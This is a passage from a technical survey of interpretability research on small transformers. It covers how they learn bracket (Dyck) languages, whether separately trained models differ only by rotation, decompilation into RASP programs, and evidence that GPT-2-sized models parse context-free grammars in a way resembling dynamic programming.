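The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because predicting the next bracket requires different information in each language. In Shuffle-k, the depths determine which brackets are legal, so depth information has to reach the output. In a Dyck language with 20 types, the next closing bracket depends on the type of the stack top. Depth may help an attention head find that bracket, but once the head has copied the type, the choice of closing bracket no longer depends on depth. Removing depth from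 the final vectors should then ruin performance in Shuffle-k and barely affect it in Dyck(20, 10), as the two studies found.

None of these studies tests this inference directly. Their models also differ in depth, number of heads and scoring, any of which could contribute to the contrast.

An experiment by Jiang shows that the required output affects what a model encodes. Jiang trained two groups of four-layer transformers on the same Dyck strings with two bracket types, one group to output the depth and the other to output the type of the bracket on top of the stack. Jiang then probed both groups for that type, using strings chosen so that neither the bracket counts nor the last four tokens revealed it. In the third layer, the probes were 96% accurate for the models trained on type and 54% accurate for those trained on depth, where guessing would give 50%. The difference did not reappear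 at 1.4 billion parameters, so Jiang limits the claim to the small models. The experiment also did not test whether a model trained on type needs depth.

A direct test would remove depth at two places in the same Dyck(20, 10) model. The researcher would first train depth probes on the vectors between the two layers, remove the probes' directions repeatedly until new probes failed, and rerun the second layer. If the head uses depth to find the stack top, it should stop attending there, and long-distance accuracy should fall sharply. Removing equally many random directions should do much less damage. Removing depth just before the output layer should leave long-distance accuracy almost unchanged. To rule out differences in architecture as an explanation, the researcher could train the same architecture on Shuffle-20 and again remove depth just before the output layer, which should then greatly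 reduce accuracy.

Changing the depth would be more informative than removing it. In the string `[ ( { ( ) ( )`, the depth at position 7 is 3, and the next closing bracket must be `}`. In `[ { { } } ( )`, the depth at the same position is 1. A researcher could copy only the depth component at position 7 from the second run into the first, between the two layers. A lookup network should then attend to the `[` at position 1 and predict `]`. A network that sums the whole stack should also predict `]`, because it uses depth to select a slot, but its attention should not change. If the prediction remains `}`, the model probably doesn't use that depth signal to find its closing brackets.

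## Comparing separately trained models and simplified versions of them

Ablation and patching show how one trained model works. A second model with the same architecture and accuracy may work differently, and researchers need to know which of its differences matter. The same problem arises when they replace a model with a simpler version they can understand, because the two may give the same outputs on familiar strings but different outputs on new ones.

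### Three ways accurate models can differ

Two models may run the same computation in different coordinates. Suppose one model stores the depth in the first entry of a vector and the type of bracket on top of the stack in the second, so that a depth of 2 with a round bracket on top is (2, 1). Another model stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 2). A probe that reads the depth from the first entry correctly returns 2 on the first model but returns −1 on the second.

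In general, if R is a rotation and x is a vector in the first model, the second model can store Rx. Every matrix W that reads from the residual stream becomes WRᵀ, and the result is unchanged:

(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

Every matrix that writes to the residual stream must be multiplied by R as well. Layer normalization that only rescales the vector allows any rotation, once its learned scaling factors have been absorbed into the neighboring weights. Standard layer normalization also subtracts the mean, so it allows only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

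Models may also carry out the same steps in different heads or layers. Swapping two heads within a layer only relabels them, but moving a step to another layer is a larger change because a head can use only what earlier layers have computed. For example, the model whose specialized attention was in the first layer could not have done the usual lookup there.

Finally, models may use different algorithms, such as looking up the stack top or summing the whole stack, and unfamiliar inputs sometimes expose the difference. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies models that classify whole bracket strings as valid or invalid. The invalid training strings have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and are also improperly nested, so a model can classify every training string correctly by checking only the counts or only the nesting. The string `) (` distinguishes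 the two checks because its counts are equal but its nesting is wrong.

Some of these classifiers have attention heads that track the nesting, and models with such heads are more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. However, ablating these heads does not always weaken that behavior, and ablating one kind strengthens it. A head can therefore be a good sign of which algorithm a model uses without implementing that algorithm.

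Ideally, a comparison of two models should detect differences in their algorithms and ignore differences in coordinates and location. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) proposes basing explanations on whatever stays the same across training runs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method to estimate whether two models share an interpretation before anyone has found it. Most of the evidence from bracket models comes from more specific approaches: simplifying a model, rotating one model onto another, and translating models into programs.

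### A simplified model that fails on new structures

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on 200,000 strings from Dyck(20, 10). They used vectors of 32 numbers, the smallest width that reliably gave over 99% accuracy. The trained models resembled the lookup network. The first layer attended broadly, with opening and closing brackets on opposite sides of the value space. In the second layer, the direction of the keys and queries encoded depth, and their length encoded position. The second-layer head put nearly all its attention on the bracket at the top of the stack.

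The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. For the first two, they collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings. The first method used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these vectors were largest and kept only the first few. The second grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the center of its cluster. The third, one-hot attention, kept the keys and queries unchanged but replaced the softmax with hard attention.

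To test the simplified models, they sorted new strings by structure, meaning the order of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. The strings `( [ ] )` and `{ ( ) }` have the same structure. Ten pairs of brackets can form 16,796 structures and 20 pairs can form over 6.5 billion, so longer test strings almost always have a structure absent from the training data. The table shows the results as long-distance accuracy.

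| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | Keys and queries cut to four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures, new bracket types | Perfect | Almost always the same prediction | Faithful |
| New structures, up to 32 tokens | Nearly perfect | Often a different prediction | Faithful |
| New structures, over 32 tokens | Nearly perfect | Often a different prediction | Faithful |
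| Greater depths | About 75% | Often a different prediction | Slightly more accurate than the original |

Length is unlikely to explain the gap between the first row and the third. Strings with familiar structures have at most 30 tokens, but the simplified model also fails on new structures of similar length (second row).

Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, which may not match how much the model needs them. Friedman and colleagues found that one prominent direction encoded whether the depth was odd or even. Imagine a model with these keys, and a query at each depth equal to the key:

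| Depth | Key | Key after keeping one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, −1) | −3 |
| 2 | (3, −1) | 3 |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | −3 |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 3 |

The first entry accounts for 90% of the variation. At depth 2, the full query scores 10 against a key at depth 2 and 8 against a key at depth 4. After the simplification, both scores are 9, so the head no longer distinguishes the two depths. This loss would not show up on strings that never go deeper than 2, because they have only one even depth.

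The errors in the real models fit this explanation. On new structures, the simplified head usually attended too early in the string, and it was off by an even number of positions. When the original model made mistakes on deeply nested strings, it also tended to attend to a depth two levels higher or lower than the correct one. But an eight-dimensional version also failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The original model probably uses additional directions for depths beyond those in its training data, and an analysis of training strings can drop these directions because they aren't needed there.

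One-hot attention, by contrast, makes the model look better than it is. On deeply nested strings, the original head often gave its highest weight to the correct bracket but put enough weight elsewhere to make the prediction wrong. Moving all the weight to that bracket corrected some of these errors. A researcher who studied only the one-hot version would correctly identify which bracket the head attends to most, but would overestimate how well the model generalizes to greater depths.

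Results were consistent across three seeds, and Friedman and colleagues found the same gap in larger models they trained on Java functions. When they simplified one head at a time, the models' predictions changed more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. It did not appear on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

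Near-perfect agreement with the original model on familiar strings is therefore weak evidence for a simplified version, so researchers should test both on the same unfamiliar strings. The lookup account of these models could still be correct.

### Whether seeds differ by a rotation

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, made the strongest claim that separately trained models differ only in their coordinates. The paper's bracket model handles three bracket types and has two layers with four heads each, 64 numbers per vector and 104,448 parameters. At each position it outputs the current bracket's type, the depth (up to 8) and whether the string has been valid so far, whereas the language models described so far predict the next token. It is trained on the correct answers for all three outputs, so a depth counter is less surprising here than in a model that never sees a depth label.

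McCann assigned these roles to the main components:

1. A first-layer head attends almost uniformly to compute the running average of the brackets, and the feed-forward layer multiplies it by the position and rounds it to a depth. Ablating this head did more damage than ablating any other.
2. Another first-layer head looks for the nearest opening bracket of the same type as the current one. The feed-forward layer flags a closing bracket that has no match.
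3. A second-layer head averages the flags over the string so far. If the average is above zero, the string is invalid, and it stays invalid whatever comes later.

This description cannot be complete. Taken literally, it would accept `( [ ) ]`, because there is a round opener before the `)`. To reject the string, the model must also somehow use the order of the open brackets.

McCann's checks on the single model could not have revealed the omission. The specification is the trained network itself with labels on its parts, so its weights and ablation effects automatically match the network's, as McCann acknowledges. The one meaningful check compared the model's outputs with the correct answers. The average divergence was 0.000174, above the limit of 0.0001 McCann had set in advance, mainly because the model was unsure between neighboring depths.

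The rotation claim comes from comparing models trained from different random seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few learned features, on one model's vectors. When applied to a second model, it reconstructed the vectors less accurately than predicting their average. McCann then ran both models on the same strings and calculated the rotation that brought the second model's vectors closest to the first's. After this rotation, the autoencoder explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance at every internal point tested, nearly as much as on the model it was trained on.

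In the main group of five models, four were trained with input and output weights copied from the first and kept frozen, so all five had the same directions at the input and output. For example, a steering vector that shifted the reported depth worked equally well on the other seeds because the shared output weights fix the direction for depth. Five more models, trained independently, are a fairer test of the rotation claim. Rotation restored their reconstruction to between 96.5% and 98.7%, so the result does not depend on shared weights. The result also held, somewhat less well, for nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a small language model trained on ordinary text.

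There are reasons to doubt that a rotation explains everything. The autoencoder also reconstructed 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real vectors, so good reconstruction requires little more than matching those statistics. A stricter test is whether each feature responds to the same brackets in both models. In the main group, the average correlation between a feature's responses in two seeds was between 0.03 and 0.51 before rotation and rose to between 0.27 and 0.74 after it. Within one model, the correlation was at least 0.96.

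McCann also fitted a separate rotation at each point in the network, but a true change of coordinates needs one rotation for the whole residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the running sum. The fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones, but this would also be true if the two models had nothing in common, since fitting a rotation between two unrelated sets of random vectors gives a random rotation.

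The most serious difficulty comes from ablation. Rotating a model does not change how much its loss rises when a given head is removed. If seeds differed only by rotation and head order, the effects of ablating components in one model should therefore perfectly predict the effects in another. McCann aligned each seed with the first, then compared the ten components (eight heads and two feed-forward layers).

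| Seeds compared | Correlation of ablation effects |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.54 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.63 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.52 |

These correlations account for only 27% to 48% of the variance, even though the models share their input and output weights and behave almost identically. Some of the shortfall may come from pairing the wrong heads, since the alignment search started from 16 random orderings and could have missed the best one. With only ten components, a single wrong pairing has a large effect. Still, the models most likely encode much the same information, up to a rotation, but split the computation differently among their components. McCann's attempts to align the weights also support this interpretation, as the remaining mismatch was over 260 times the chosen limit.

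### Translating a transformer into a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, avoided the problem of coordinates by rewriting each model in terms of tokens and positions. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their version has four main operations:

- `select` computes attention scores.
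- `aggregate` averages a variable with the resulting weights.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position, as a feed-forward layer does.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the output tokens.

The translation follows every route by which information can reach the output. At the start, the residual stream is a token vector plus a position vector, or E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the embedding matrices. The attention score is a product of two such sums, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The first of these is

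tokenᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token

where Q and K are the query and key matrices. The matrix in parentheses has one row and one column for each token, and its entries indicate how strongly each token attends to each other token. Rotating the residual stream changes E, Q and K but leaves this product the same, so two models that differ only by a rotation give identical programs.

Layer normalization does not split up this way, so the method replaces it with a fixed linear map. This works only if the model behaves almost the same afterward. Huang and colleagues proved that the translation is exact under that condition. But it is very long for all but the smallest models, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. The translation has 13 lines for a model with one layer and one head, and about 16 million for a model with four layers and four heads.

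Most of these lines are unnecessary. To find the ones that matter, the researchers added an adjustable gate to each connection that could replace the information passing through it with a learned constant. They trained the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the original model's. To keep the problem manageable, they pruned whole heads and feed-forward layers first, then individual routes, and finally the separate terms in the attention scores. Where possible, they replaced the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "attend to the same token."

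A translation counted as successful if the program agreed with the model on at least 90% of test strings. To agree on a string, the two had to give the same answer at every position. For formal languages, that answer is the full set of legal next symbols. The models had trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, but the programs had to match them on strings of up to 150.

The bracket languages in this study all have a single bracket type, and they have four different depth limits. Huang and colleagues use the name Dyck-2 for Dyck(1, 2), which has one bracket type and a depth limit of 2. Other papers often use that name for a language with two bracket types.

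| Language | Model | Lines in program | Agreement with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck(1, 2) | 1 layer, 1 head | 9 | 100% |
| Dyck(1, 3) | 1 layer, 1 head | No program found | |
| Dyck(1, 4) | 1 layer, 2 heads | 4 | 99% |
| Dyck(1, 12) | 4 layers, 2 heads | 14 | 99% |

The program for Dyck(1, 4) averages over all tokens so far with equal weights, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. It then treats an opening bracket as legal if the opening share minus the closing share is less than four times the start token's share. It treats a closing bracket as legal if the opening share is larger than the closing share, and lets the string end if the two are equal.

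| String so far | Start share | Opening share | Closing share | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `( )` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | `(` or end |
| `( ( )` | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | `(` or `)` |
| `( ( ( (` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | `)` |

There is always exactly one start token, so its share provides the scale that an average otherwise lacks, as in the depth-counting constructions described earlier. The evidence here is that a trained model does this, and that the count is enough to reproduce nearly all its behavior.

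The other two programs compute the same count less cleanly. In Dyck(1, 2), opening and closing brackets get different amounts of attention, which distorts the shares, and later steps have to correct the distortion. Huang and colleagues connect this to the unbalanced attention that Wen and colleagues studied, and note that the program is still perfectly accurate up to length 150. In Dyck(1, 12), a second head partly corrects the errors of a uniform head.

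In the main experiments, the method failed on every model that did not generalize to longer strings. Among the formal languages, it found programs for nine of the 14 whose models generalized and none of the three whose models did not. Huang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that transformers generalize to longer inputs when they have learned a short program.

Part of the failure may come from the test, which requires a program to reproduce a model's erratic mistakes on long strings. To check, the researchers took six models with nearly perfect accuracy at the training lengths and required a match only at those lengths. Three of the six could then be translated into programs.

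Translation can also fail when a model's algorithm is simple. The Dyck(1, 3) model was 100% accurate at all lengths, but it stopped working once its layer normalization became linear. Several constructions in earlier sections depend on normalization to undo the division by the string's length, so a model that had learned one of them would probably fail for the same reason.

Huang and colleagues also trained models from ten seeds on each of eight other tasks, such as finding the most frequent symbol in a string. This let them distinguish changes in where a model runs an algorithm from changes in the algorithm itself. At least three of these models could be translated into programs even though they did not generalize to longer strings, so the link between translation and generalization is not strict. The table shows four of the tasks. A circuit is the set of connections left after pruning,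 so it depends on which heads and layers the model uses, while a program does not.

| Task | Models translated, out of 10 | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More common of two symbols | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Copying a string backward | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copying a string with no repeated pairs | 7 | 7 | 4 |

In the first two tasks, the models from all seeds learned the same program, but often in different places in the network. In the last two, they learned several programs, although some may be minor variants. A model can change its program after reaching full accuracy. To copy a string with no repeated pairs, a model has to find where the last two symbols occurred earlier and output the symbol that came next. At step 3,300 of training, one model did this by adding two attention scores, one for each symbol. By the end, its feed-forward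 layer combined three neighboring symbols into a single feature, and accuracy had barely changed.

No one has yet reported a comparison of models trained from several seeds, and simplified versions of them, on a Dyck language with two or more bracket types. With one type, counting is enough, so the simplified programs cannot show whether a model looks up the top of the stack or sums the whole stack.

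### Why studies disagree about attention

Some researchers found sharp attention to the stack top and others did not, possibly because their models use different algorithms. The models are small, and most have two layers, but they learned quite different languages.

| Study | Language | Length of training strings | Second-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, with start token | 1 to 4 types, no depth limit | Up to 50 | Mostly on the stack top |
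| Ebrahimi and colleagues, no start token | 2 types, no depth limit | Up to 50 | Almost never follows the stack |
| Wen and colleagues | Dyck(2, 4) | Under 28 | Varies widely between seeds |
| Friedman and colleagues | Dyck(20, 10) | Up to 512 | Nearly all on the stack top |
| Sharma and colleagues | Dyck(20, 10) to Dyck(40, 18) | Often dozens of tokens | About 98% or more on the stack top |

Larger languages and longer strings may lead models to use lookup instead of a summed stack. A summed stack must store every open bracket, while a lookup has to retrieve only one bracket's type. With one coordinate for each combination of type and depth, the stack takes 8 coordinates for Dyck(2, 4) and 200 for Dyck(20, 10). A binary code for the types reduces the 200 to 50, which is still more than the 32 numbers per vector in Friedman and colleagues' models. Longer strings also make summing less reliable,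 because small errors in cancelling matched pairs add up, as the balance condition implies.

The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Ebrahimi and colleagues found sharp attention with only two bracket types, short strings and 256 numbers per vector, so sharp attention requires neither a large language nor a shortage of space. In their models, sharp attention depended on the start token, but Wen and colleagues' design has a start token too. Wen and colleagues report that attention usually failed to follow the stack when they tested a wide range of bracket distributions and architectures, which suggests their result is not specific to Dyck(2, 4).

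The amount of data seems less important. Sharp attention appeared with 10,000 training strings in Sharma and colleagues' work, 32,000 in Ebrahimi and colleagues' and 200,000 in Friedman and colleagues'. Training length may matter more, because a model can change its program after its accuracy levels off. Sharma and colleagues trained their main models for 500,000 steps, using each string about 6,400 times, while Friedman and colleagues used each string about 64 times. But both sets of models developed sharp attention, so very long training is not required.

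Training one architecture on both Dyck(2, 4) and Dyck(20, 10), with the same string lengths and number of steps, would isolate the effect of language size. Varying the width would then test the explanation based on space. If that explanation is right, wider models trained on Dyck(20, 10) should rely less on lookup.

Some of the disagreement may also come from how the studies measure attention. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked only whether some head gave its highest weight to the stack top. A head that puts 30% of its weight there and 7% on each of ten other positions passes this test, but it would score only 0.30 on Sharma and colleagues' measure, the share of attention on the stack top. Wen and colleagues' measure could differ even between two heads that both favor the stack top. Applying all three measures to the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of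 measure.

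## Parsing ambiguous grammars by combining spans

A greedy parser groups symbols as soon as they fit a rule and never revises a grouping. This works for Dyck languages because the brackets mark where every span begins and ends. When the parser reads a closing bracket, it can immediately match that bracket with the one on top of the stack, because nothing later in the string can change the match.

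Many grammars give no such marks. This one has the tokens x and y:

- S → P Q
- P → x y
- P → x y x
- Q → y y
- Q → x y y

The string `x y x y y` belongs to this language, but a greedy parser fails on it because it groups the first two tokens as a P and the next two as another P, which leaves a single `y` that fits no rule. The string has two parse trees, one with the groups `x y` and `x y y` and the other with `x y x` and `y y`. To find either tree, a parser has to consider several groupings of the same tokens, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the length of the string.

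### A table of spans

Dynamic programming avoids trying every combination by recording once, for each span, which symbols could have produced it. The table has these entries:

DP(i, j, a) = 1 if the tokens after position i, up to and including position j, can come from symbol a, and 0 otherwise

A span of one token matches that token. For longer spans, the parser tries every rule and every place to cut the span in two:

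DP(i, j, a) = 1 if there is a rule a → b c and a cut k between i and j such that DP(i, k, b) = 1 and DP(k, j, c) = 1

A rule with three symbols on the right needs two cuts. The parser fills in the short spans first, so the answers it needs for a longer span are already in the table. Here are the nonterminals with an entry of 1 for each span of `x y x y y` that has at least two tokens:

| Start i | End j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 | j = 5 |
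|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | P | none | S |
| 1 | | none | none | none |
| 2 | | | P | Q |
| 3 | | | | Q |

For the whole string, the parser tries the rule S → P Q at each possible cut. Cutting after position 2 or position 3 gives a P followed by a Q. The other two cuts fail because neither the first token alone nor the first four tokens together form a P. Since at least one cut works, DP(0, 5, S) = 1 and the string is valid.

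The P from position 2 to position 4 is the grouping that got the greedy parser stuck. The entry is correct because P can produce `x y`, but it isn't part of either parse tree. It causes no problem here because the table also holds the alternatives.

A string of n tokens has about n²/2 spans. Matching a three-symbol rule to a span requires two cuts, so the work of trying every combination grows as n⁴. Splitting each rule into two shorter ones, such as P → x R and R → y x, leaves only one cut per span and reduces the growth to n³.

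This table checks a finished string, whereas a language model has to predict the next token. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe a second table for that purpose. Its entry DP₂(j, a) is 1 if symbol a can follow the first j tokens. For a rule b → c a, the recurrence is

DP₂(j, a) = 1 if, for some earlier position i, DP₂(i, b) = 1 and DP(i, j, c) = 1

In words, if b could begin after position i, and the tokens since then form a c, then a can come next. (Whenever b can come next, so can the first symbol of any of its rules.)

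After `x y x`, for example, P may have just ended, so Q comes next and can begin with x or y. Or P may have ended one token earlier, and the last x starts `x y y`, so only y can follow. A perfect model must also weigh these readings by their probabilities. If all the rules for a symbol are equally likely, the first reading is twice as probable as the second, so the next token is x with probability 1/3 and y with probability 2/3.

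### Layered grammars with three tokens

To find out whether transformers learn to parse this way, Allen-Zhu and Li designed grammars in which short stretches of text reveal little about the tree. Each grammar has seven levels. Level 1 is the root, levels 2 to 6 have three nonterminals each, and level 7 consists of the tokens 1, 2 and 3. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, and a symbol's rules are all equally likely. Six rounds of replacement give strings of 64 to 729 tokens.

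There are five main grammars, in increasing order of difficulty:

| Grammar | Rules per nonterminal | Median length | Length at 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 2 | 278 | 342 |
| cfg3i | 2 | 307 | 386 |
| cfg3h | 2 or 3 | 238 | 300 |
| cfg3g | 3 | 258 | 341 |
| cfg3f | 3 or 4 | 247 | 364 |

In cfg3b, two neighboring symbols in a rule are always different, which gives a parser some help. The other grammars drop this restriction.

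These are the rules of cfg3f that produce tokens:

- 7 → 2 2 1, 3 2 2, 3 1 2 or 3 2
- 8 → 3 1 1, 1 2 or 3 3 1
- 9 → 1 2 1, 3 3 or 1 1

The tokens `3 3 1` may form the symbol 8, or `3 3` may form a 9 and the `1` may begin another symbol. The same ambiguity occurs at every higher level, where the parser has to group symbols that are themselves uncertain.

The grammars are harder because they have few symbols. Allen-Zhu and Li also built two grammars with up to 81 symbols per level. Transformers learned these easily because a pair of neighboring symbols often has only one possible parent. English grammars are easier to parse for the same reason. In one derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English text, an adverb followed by an adjective must belong to an adjective phrase. Its sentences are also much shorter, averaging 28 words compared with over 200 tokens for the layered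 grammars.

### How well the models complete strings

The models have the design of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, 768 numbers per vector and 86 million parameters, so they are far larger than the bracket models in earlier sections. Each was trained on 4.9 billion tokens of newly generated strings. Allen-Zhu and Li compared five versions that differ mainly in what determines their attention:

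| Version | What determines attention |
|---|---|
| Absolute | Content, with a learned encoding added for each position |
| Relative | Content and the distance between tokens |
| Rotary | Content, with queries and keys rotated by an angle that depends on position |
| Distance-only | Only the distance between tokens |
| Uniform | Nothing; each head averages a fixed number of previous tokens |

The uniform version has eight heads per layer, which average the previous 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 tokens, respectively. These attention weights are fixed during training. The weights in distance-only attention are learned, but after training they are also the same for every string.

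To test a model, the researchers had it generate a string from the beginning or continue a valid prefix of 50 tokens. They sampled from its unaltered probabilities and used dynamic programming to check whether the complete string was valid. The test is demanding because a single bad token makes the string invalid. A model with a 0.1% chance of error at each token would produce a valid string of 250 tokens only 78% of the time.

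The relative and rotary versions were nearly perfect even on the hardest grammars. The absolute version did not learn cfg3g and cfg3f well. The distance-only and uniform versions, which use fixed averages instead of learned attention, did much better than the absolute version, but not as well as the relative and rotary ones. The uniform model's wider vectors (1,024 numbers) may have helped it, but the distance-only model has the standard width.

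Valid strings alone do not show that a model has learned the right probabilities. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore compared the model's next-token probabilities with the true ones on 20,000 strings, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

divergence = sum over tokens of (true probability) × log(true probability / model's probability)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. In the small grammar above, the correct probabilities for x and y after `x y x` are 1/3 and 2/3, so a model that gave them equal probability would have a divergence of about 0.057 at that position.

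On the Penn Treebank grammar, a model with only 135,000 parameters had a divergence below 0.01 and produced valid sentences about 95% of the time. A model with 1.3 million parameters reached about 0.001 and 99%. Models this small could not learn cfg3f, which Allen-Zhu and Li say is at the limit of what GPT-2 small can learn. On the layered grammars, they also compared how often each symbol appears at each position in the models' strings with the true frequencies. The two matched closely, except for the absolute version on cfg3g and cfg3f.

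The models cannot have succeeded by memorizing strings. Allen-Zhu and Li looked at the sequences of nonterminals partway down the tree in 20,000 generated strings and found no repeats. If a model could produce only N different sequences, with equal probability, repeats would become likely after about √N samples. The lack of repeats therefore implies that the model can produce at least hundreds of millions of sequences, more than it has parameters.

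The models also worked when each token of cfg3i was replaced by a class of words, with a total of 90 or 300 words. The relative version still produced valid strings at least 92% of the time in all eight variants, including those where a word could belong to several classes. The embeddings of words in the same class grouped together, so the model had learned the classes without being given them.

Errors in the prefix were a greater problem. When the researchers randomly replaced tokens in a prefix at a rate of 15%, models trained on valid strings continued it correctly only about 30% of the time, judged against the original prefix. Adding strings with errors to the training data raised this to 60–82%, depending on the kind of error. The tables above would not help with such prefixes, since the grammar may have no rule that accounts for them.

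### Reading the parse tree from the vectors

To find out how the models parse, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to read the parse tree from the last layer's vectors. For each token and each level, one probe predicts the nonterminal whose span contains the token, and another predicts whether a span at that level ends there. For the tree of `x y x y y` with the groups `x y x` and `y y`, the correct answers are:

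| | x | y | x | y | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonterminal | P | P | P | Q | Q |
| Span ends here | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The causal mask creates a difficulty for such a probe. The vector at the first x cannot contain information about later tokens, which may determine the nonterminal. The probe therefore combines vectors from the whole string:

prediction for token i = sum over positions k and probe heads r of w(r, i, k) × f(r, vector at k)

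The probe has 16 heads, and each f is a linear map. The weight w(r, i, k) depends only on the two positions, not on the tokens, so the probe is linear in the vectors. The probe cannot search for the end of a span, whose position varies from string to string, so the model itself must do most of the parsing.

The table gives the accuracy in percent for the nonterminals of cfg3f. Level 6 is just above the tokens and level 2 is just below the root. The last two rows are for DeBERTa and a transformer with random weights. DeBERTa is an encoder that reads the string in both directions and learns to fill in masked tokens.

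| Model | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| Relative | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Rotary | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Distance-only | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Uniform | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

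Training makes the tree easier to read. At level 4, probe accuracy rises from 45% with random weights to about 95% after training. The gap is smaller near the root, where a probe can do fairly well from position alone. For instance, three of the four root rules in cfg3f begin with the symbol 20, so guessing 20 for an early token is right about three times in four.

DeBERTa does slightly better than the other models just above the tokens and much worse near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that filling in a masked token may require only the 20 or so tokens around it, while generating a whole valid string requires the larger structure. DeBERTa differs from the other models in both training task and attention, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

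Accuracy for span ends is higher but harder to interpret. At level 5, it is 98.8% for the relative model and 85.6% for the random one. At level 2, it is 99.8% and 99.4%, but a cfg3f string has only two or three spans at that level, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about 99% of the time.

### Why symbols are stored at the ends of spans

Allen-Zhu and Li then restricted the probes to the vector at a single position, or to that vector and its immediate neighbors. A probe at the end of a span could still recover the span's nonterminal almost perfectly. DeBERTa did not store the nonterminals near the root this way.

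The causal mask makes the end of a span the natural place to store DP(i, j, a). Position j is the first whose vector can include information from the whole span, so no earlier vector can contain this answer. All later positions can then retrieve it through attention. DeBERTa can read in both directions, so this reason to favor the end over the start or the middle does not apply to it.

Sometimes the last token of a span isn't enough to show that the span has ended. After `3 3`, a model of cfg3f cannot determine whether a 9 is complete until it has read further, because if the next token is 1, `3 3 1` might form an 8. The researchers therefore also let the probe read the neighboring vectors.

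Deeper layers contain more of the tree, with nonterminals near the tokens readable in early layers and those near the root only in later ones. We would expect this order if each layer combined short spans into longer ones, but almost any method that builds large structures from small ones would produce it.

### Attention between the ends of spans

A parser also has to retrieve the stored answers, so Allen-Zhu and Li examined where the models attend. The strongest pattern depended only on the distance between tokens. Some heads attended mainly to nearby tokens and others to distant ones, even in the model with absolute positions. This pattern could obscure any effect of the parse tree or be mistaken for one, because a head that attends mainly to nearby tokens will also attend more to nearby span ends.

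They therefore averaged each head's attention over all pairs of tokens at the same distance and subtracted this average:

adjusted attention from j to i = attention from j to i − average attention at distance j − i

Suppose a head gives an average of 4% of its attention to the token 20 positions back. If it gives 10% when that token ends a span, the adjusted attention is 6 percentage points.

The adjusted attention followed the parse tree. It was highest for tokens at the exact end of a span and dropped sharply for the tokens next to them. It was also higher when the attending token was at the end of a span. Moving the attending token by one position made less difference than moving the attended token, perhaps because the model needs another token or so to determine that the span has ended.

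Finally, adjusted attention from the end of a span was highest to the nearest earlier ends and fell with distance. The researchers measured distance in spans, not tokens, by counting how many spans apart two ends were at the level of the earlier one. The pattern held for ends at the same level and at different levels, and different layers specialized in different levels.

### How storage and retrieval match the recurrence

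The probes and the attention pattern together suggest how a transformer could carry out the recurrence. For the tree of `x y x y y` that groups the first three tokens, the steps correspond as follows.

| Dynamic program | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Store DP(0, 3, P) = 1 | The vector at position 3 encodes P |
| Store DP(3, 5, Q) = 1 | The vector at position 5 encodes Q |
| Look up the span before the cut at 3 | A head at position 5 attends to position 3, the nearest earlier span end |
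| Apply S → P Q | The feed-forward layer adds S to the vector at position 5 |

Predicting the next token requires a similar lookup. Suppose the model has read `x y x y` and P ended at position 3, so position 3 stores the information that Q can come next. A head at position 4 attends to position 3 and retrieves this information. Since the token at position 4 is the first y of `y y`, another y can follow. Here, position 3 is the end of a span at a different level, which also fits the attention pattern.

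Allen-Zhu and Li call the entries that make up the actual parse tree the "backbone" of the table. These entries alone are enough to certify that a string is valid, and they are exactly the ones the probes test. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that what the models store and how they attend are strong evidence that they largely mimic dynamic programming, whichever version of it a model uses.

### How far the evidence goes

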